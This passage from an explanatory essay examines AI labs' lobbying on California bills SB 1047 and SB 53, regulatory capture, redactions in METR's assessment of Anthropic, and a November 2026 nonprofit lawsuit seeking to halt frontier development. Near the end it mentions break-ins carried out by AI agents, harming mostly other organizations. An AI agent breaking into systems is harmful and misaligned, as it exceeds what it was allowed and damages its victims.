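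The lobbying record only partly fits the theory. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next year, and Amodei campaigned against a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI without replacing their rules with a federal law. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

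In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far focused on modest measures such as transparency laws, export controls and data on jobs, because nothing more had felt possible. Transparency laws put little burden on small competitors. Anthropic has thus usually asked for more regulation than its rivals wanted, but until this autumn it rarely asked for rules that would have cost it much.

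OpenAI's record looks more like an effort to avoid regulation than to capture it. Critics quoted by Fortune called the company's April policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint about Anthropic. But one of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised OpenAI's suggestions on auditing and incident reporting.

Lawmakers can reduce the danger of capture by exempting small developers. SB 53 does this by applying its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but that threshold is becoming outdated. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. Lowering the threshold to cover such models would also cover more small companies, so revenue is probably the better test of who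 can afford to comply. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, so any exemption leaves some of that risk in place.

A rule can be right even if the person proposing it stands to gain. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. The bootleggers' profits gave legislators a reason to check who had drafted the exceptions to the bans, but didn't show that the Baptists were wrong about drink.

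### Secrecy and the number of suppliers

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying through fear, and warned that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. He argued that if people believe published research and open models are dangerous, labs will publish less and customers will have fewer suppliers to choose from. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time, so LeCun's employer also had an interest in the outcome.

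Some evidence already supports the part about secrecy. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real safety reason, but a company protecting trade secrets would say the same thing, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

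METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than silent editing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further by giving figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Fear of AI has led Anthropic to disclose more about the pace of its AI development and less about its methods.

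Nobody has enacted the proposed limits, so it is too early to test the prediction about suppliers. In Gan's model, risk falls when fewer labs race, so people who accept the models of competition and worry mainly about the race might not mind having fewer suppliers. People who worry about who will control the technology have good reason to object. LeCun and the labs disagree largely about which of these dangers is greater, and better evidence about Amodei's motives would not resolve that disagreement.

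### A lawsuit built on the leaders' warnings

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The plaintiffs assume that the labs are telling the truth, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", whereas critics such as Sacks think the labs exaggerate the danger.

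The California nonprofits want much stricter limits than the companies have offered. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own. Such an order would block future sales of those systems as well as their training.

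The warnings help the plaintiffs show that the companies knew of the danger, but not that building a stronger model is illegal. Under California's unfair competition law, the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that ordinary frontier research is an unlawful or unfair business practice. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property themselves, which is hard when the main harm they fear has not happened. They can cite the break-ins by AI agents as more concrete harm, but the victims were mostly other organizations.

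As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Even if the suit fails, it may affect how the companies talk about risk. Executives could mislead investors by playing down the danger, but if they describe it frankly, plaintiffs may quote them in later complaints, so company lawyers will probably prefer vague warnings.
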